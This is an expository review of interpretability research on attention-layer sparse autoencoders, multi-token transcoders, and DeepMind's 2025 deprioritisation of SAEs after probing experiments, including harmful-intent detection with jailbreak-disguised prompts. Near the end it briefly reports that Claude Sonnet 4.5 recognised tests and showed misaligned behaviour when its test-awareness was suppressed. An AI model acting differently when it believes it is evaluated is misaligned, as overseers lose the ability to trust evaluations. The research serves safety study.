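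In January 2024, the team's best candidate for a behaviour spread over several heads was the two-layer model's feature for questions beginning with "Which". Three heads each accounted for more than 10% of its variance, and for activations above 2, over 95% of the variance came from earlier "Which" tokens. But the heads behaved slightly differently: in a text with two such questions, head 1.7 attended mostly to the latest "Which", while head 1.3 attended about equally to both. The feature might be one behaviour that the heads share, or the sum of several similar ones. The team did not think they had enough evidence to decide, and they found the concept of attention head superposition poorly defined.

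Anthropic's interpretability team returned to the question in April 2025. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe a tool they call a multi-token transcoder, which learns to predict an attention layer's output from the residual stream that enters the layer. Each feature has a strength f_i(s) at every earlier token s, and the transcoder carries it forward using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Leaving out biases, the predicted output at the current token is

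output = Σ_i d_i Σ_s (Σ_h α_ih A_hs) f_i(s)

Here A_hs is the attention of head h to token s, α_ih is a learned weight for how much feature i relies on head h, and d_i is the direction feature i writes. Unlike an attention-output SAE feature, each of these features has a fixed set of heads, and a researcher can see where its information comes from and where it goes. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

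Jermyn and colleagues tested for superposition by restricting every feature to a single head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features looked harder to interpret. They also trained one SAE jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs at the same error.

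The Anthropic team considers these results significant evidence that models spread attention features over both heads and layers. But at least the second experiment could have a less interesting explanation, which is redundancy between layers. The researchers chose layers 4 and 10 because both contain clear induction heads, so the two layers may often copy the same information, and a joint dictionary would need fewer features because it could describe that information once. This could happen even if every head were intelligible on its own. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some features extend over several heads, but wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The "Which" feature doesn't qualify, because each of its main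 heads visibly attends to "Which".

### Why a head attends where it does

Jermyn and colleagues also tried attention-output SAEs like those from 2024. The features were broadly readable and again included ones for induction and succession. The researchers added the SAE features to attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a given prompt and had until then represented only the MLP layers as features. The additions showed where in the model each attention step happened. The team found this "moderately useful", but less so than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

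A more basic limitation is that these SAEs describe an attention layer's output, which is computed after the attention patterns are set, so they can't explain why the heads attend to particular tokens. Multi-token transcoders can't explain this either, because they reuse the original attention patterns. In a multiple-choice question, the interesting part of the computation is how the heads come to attend to one answer rather than another.

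A head's attention weights come from a score that it gives each earlier token. The score depends on the residual stream at the current token, x_q, and at the earlier token, x_k. If SAEs write these as sums of features with strengths f_i and g_j, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = x_q · W x_k = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_i · W d_j) + terms with biases and errors

where W is a matrix built from the head's weights. A large term means that feature i at the current token draws the head towards feature j at the earlier one.

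Kissane and colleagues had already tried this on one route through the IOI circuit, combining their layer 5 features with Bloom's residual stream features. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the score that this route contributed. They also corrected the earlier account slightly. The S-inhibition head raised attention to the other name when the repeated name came before "and", and helped to suppress the repeated name in other prompts. Attention-output features can therefore help explain where a later head attends, but not why the heads that produced them attend where they do.

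Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the same decomposition much more widely, to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they conflicted. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

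For this work the Anthropic team chose SAEs trained on the residual stream, because when they tried attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until they dominated the results. In a multiple-choice example using the residual stream SAEs, the researchers could see heads attending to the option that carried "correct answer" features, but error terms hid much of how the model had arrived at those features. The method also explains each attention score separately, although a head's attention to one token depends on the other tokens' scores.

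Others have tried to explain attention without training SAEs. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) start from the matrix W. Its singular vectors are the pairs of directions, one for each side of the score, that W links most strongly. They prove that in a simplified setting these directions line up with the features a head responds to, and they find indirect evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the space in which a head computes its scores into small readable parts, including some for categories of meaning.

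Explaining individual examples does not by itself reveal the general rule a head follows. Luger and colleagues studied a head that joins the two tokens of a year, and in each example they found a sensible pair of features, one for a "1" and one for the three digits that follow it. Those pairs didn't suggest any limit on which years would work, but when the researchers tried one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

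## Why DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. The announcement had eight authors, including Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who had advised the 2024 attention project. Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, who had carried out that project, were not among them. The eight also included Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Tom Lieberum, who had led the papers on Gated SAEs and Gemma Scope, so the decision came from people who had done much to develop the method.

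Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained their reasons in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). Researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of them. The team thought that current SAEs were far from recovering such a list, and doubted that a definitive one exists. Imperfect SAEs can still be useful if they help people debug a model or detect deception. But the team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with such hard problems, they should already be competitive with simple methods on some useful task.

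### Detecting harmful intent

The task they chose was to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the model's activations. Given an activation x, it computes

score = w · x + b

and learns w and b from labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of k chosen features:

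score = Σ_i a_i f_i + b, summed over the k features

The team picked the features whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. They also tried a regression that favours using few features and got similar results.

The team expected SAE probes to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every entry of the activation, so it can easily learn spurious correlations (accidental patterns in its training data). A probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to do this and might transfer better.

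The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. They also put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming language. Another 3,850 examples tested the probes out of distribution, meaning on data unlike the training set. These came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

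Smith and colleagues ran the probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

A single SAE feature was generally not enough to fit even the training data, so the team tried between 2 and 50. In their summary, they report that about 20 features were enough to fit the training set, but in their detailed results they report that five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe. Both figures could be right if five features came close to fitting the data and 20 fit it, but the team does not explain the difference. SAE probes that were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt did distinctly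 worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they were trained on ordinary text rather than the chat model's conversations. The team therefore finetuned them on chat data and also trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch. The two approaches helped about equally, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

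The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On prompts from the training distribution, its AUROC was less than 0.003 below that of a probe on the original activations, but out of distribution it was 0.048 below, or 0.039 with a finetuned SAE. A drop of 0.048 takes the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe would put about one pair of prompts in twenty in the wrong order, rather than one in a thousand. The probe could use every feature at once, so a limit on the number of features cannot explain the drop. The reconstruction apparently left out information that mattered little on the training distribution but was needed outside it.

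All of these SAEs were trained on the residual stream, so the result is only indirect evidence about attention-output SAEs. Both kinds lose some information in reconstruction, but the DeepMind experiment used SAEs to classify prompts. It did not test whether they help trace what attention heads do, which is what Kissane and Krzyzanowski had used theirs for.

### The same question on 113 datasets

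*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that DeepMind's result wasn't specific to harmful intent. It compared SAE probes with simpler ones on 113 datasets. Each dataset has a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another.

The researchers tested whether adding SAEs would help someone who already had good standard tools. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured its performance on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. This guards against the common mistake of training many SAE probes and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

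With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. (An extra option can lower performance because the probe that scores best on validation data may not score best on test data.) Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since an SAE loses information and ordinary probes learn well from good data. They expected SAEs to help when the data were poor, so they tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and randomly flipping up to half of the training labels. SAEs gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

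They also tested eight datasets in which the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probe. For example, the SAE had a readable feature for the phrase "living room" that detected it in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded mostly to the English words and did not fire on the French phrase at all.

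The biggest apparent success for SAEs came from combining information across a whole prompt. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology-related task when each feature's strength was its maximum over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues had been reading only the last token, and their SAE probes beat the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. Taking the maximum over tokens raised this to 19.6%. But the baseline was still reading only the last token, so they gave it a way to use the others too:

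score = Σ_t A_t (x_t · v), where A = softmax of (x_t · q) over all tokens t

This baseline works like a small attention head. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, and v extracts the property from the tokens. When this baseline was added and both the SAE and baseline methods could use either the last token or all tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

Newer SAE designs scored better on reconstruction and sparsity, but they did not clearly improve probes either. Across eight designs released between 2023 and 2024, the researchers found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

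The two studies are not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both, and both studies rely mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. However, Kantamneni and colleagues replicated their core results on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from another group, so the problem is less likely to be specific to Gemma Scope.

Smith and colleagues call their own probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also cite work in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model, steering its behaviour, and detecting deception. The steering result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a later paper arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The DeepMind team knew of some successes, but thought most of those with a clear comparison involved narrow or artificial tasks. They argued that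 if SAEs were a major advance, good applications should not be so hard to find.

### Finding problems in the data

SAEs did help the DeepMind team prepare the experiment. In an early version of the dataset, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The team checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting questions, so the team standardised the formatting to remove this and other accidental cues.

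Without that clean-up, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same cues and done worse on new data, so its score of 0.999 is partly due to the SAE. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

Simpler methods can find such errors, though. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a punctuation feature was a surprisingly good classifier. The AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. When the researchers later ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

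Their most interesting case was a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature fired on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature clearly outperformed logistic regression, though the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences. But logistic regression could also pick out many of the suspect labels.

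In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels say that SAEs made these problems considerably easier to find, because ready-made tools let them look up what each feature responds to. They also suspect that their simpler method would miss a false cue that was only the second or third most important pattern in the data. The case for SAEs here is mostly convenience, which still matters to someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a new dataset.

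### Whether a perfect SAE would have won

The probing experiments were based on the assumption that good features should make good probes, but the DeepMind team became less sure of this after seeing the results. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary would give a poor small probe. An SAE might also represent the misleading patterns in the training data just as clearly as the useful ones, so training a probe on its features would not favor the useful ones. More ordinary possibilities are that the SAE learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them.

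A reader of the *Takeaways* post made a similar objection to the 113-dataset study, which used the same layer for every task. Some concepts may be easy to read only at other layers, and an ordinary probe can compensate by combining many weak clues, while a probe limited to a few SAE features can't. The reader concluded that the results provide little evidence about using SAEs to discover how a model works when nobody knows in advance what to look for. A reply accepted that point but argued that a tool is much less useful in practice if it captures the model's concepts and not the ones people need.

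Sam Marks, who had led earlier research on circuits made of SAE features, thought the test missed one of the best uses of interpretability. For example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies may come to rely on gender. If researchers have no data that separate gender from profession, they can't easily train the problem away, but they can inspect the SAE features and remove those related to gender. Marks had shown that this works on the biography task, though he acknowledged that deleting certain words from the text works well there too. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since researchers could usually put the same effort into collecting better data.

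These objections weaken the argument that SAE features are poor because probes built on them perform poorly. They are less effective as a defense of using SAEs to detect something already specified, which the experiments tested most directly.

### What the team gave up

The team stopped prioritising fundamental research on SAEs, meaning work to understand and improve the method itself. They were especially sceptical of further attempts to slightly improve reconstruction at the same sparsity, and were also pessimistic about related methods such as transcoders. They planned instead to compare models before and after training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

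The team said SAEs would "remain a tool in our toolkit", mainly for exploring puzzling behaviour, and that it might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the main problems. It speculated that the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs, but did not advise everyone else to stop studying them. SAEs could still be useful even if the field had given them too high a priority.

The team remained enthusiastic about simple probes. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". Around the start of December, the team published *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), which proposes judging interpretability research by its results on concrete tasks related to AI safety. In it, the team say their 2024 SAE research suffered from poor feedback because they measured progress by reconstruction and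 sparsity. They think they would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks. They also say that very small models such as GPT-2 Small, the main subject of the 2024 attention work, are too far from current systems to be a good default for exploratory research.

The DeepMind team's newest example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on existing tests but was good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this simple steering method. The DeepMind team still credit SAEs with several discoveries, such as that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. They advise using SAEs to look for something unexpected, and building a dataset for a specific test once it is clear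 what to study.

### SAEs since the decision

The same team released a larger set of SAEs in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including attention-output SAEs that again follow the 2024 recipe. The team also continued some technical development, adopting recent improvements such as a training method that makes smaller parts of the dictionary work on their own.

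Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is a lower priority. It recommends residual stream SAEs for finding features connected with a model's behaviour and transcoders for tracing circuits. The release also includes attention-output SAEs, but the announcement recommends no particular use for them.

Later comparisons with baselines have also been mixed. The pragmatic interpretability post mentions a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, but not when the text was only in English. In CLaS-Bench, a 2026 test of controlling which language a model answers in, simple directions in the residual stream scored 84.5 and directions built from SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) that the two methods used different layers, so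 the SAE may not account for the whole gap. After reviewing 138 studies, they advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when researchers know what they want to predict. They see a stronger case for SAEs when one set of features can be used for discovery or comparison across many questions.

Basic SAE research has continued elsewhere, and some of it uses the tests that SAEs had failed. The 113 datasets are now part of a standard benchmark, which *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses to compare SAE designs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the accuracy of probes on raw activations and on randomly chosen features as baselines.

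Anthropic has kept using SAEs to investigate its own models. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them valuable for characterising behaviours that matter for safety. Researchers find a worrying conversation, look for important features in it, and can then use those features to monitor other conversations. Finding the important features is hard because so many fire. If 50 fire on each token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

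Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the residual stream over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, so that a whole reply has only one set of active features. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's top feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the new features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. The new features were worse for picking out the right turn from a set of ten (74% accuracy against 95%), because ordinary features often contain exact words or phrases. Both scores compare one kind of SAE with another, so they don't show whether a simpler method would describe the conversations just as well.
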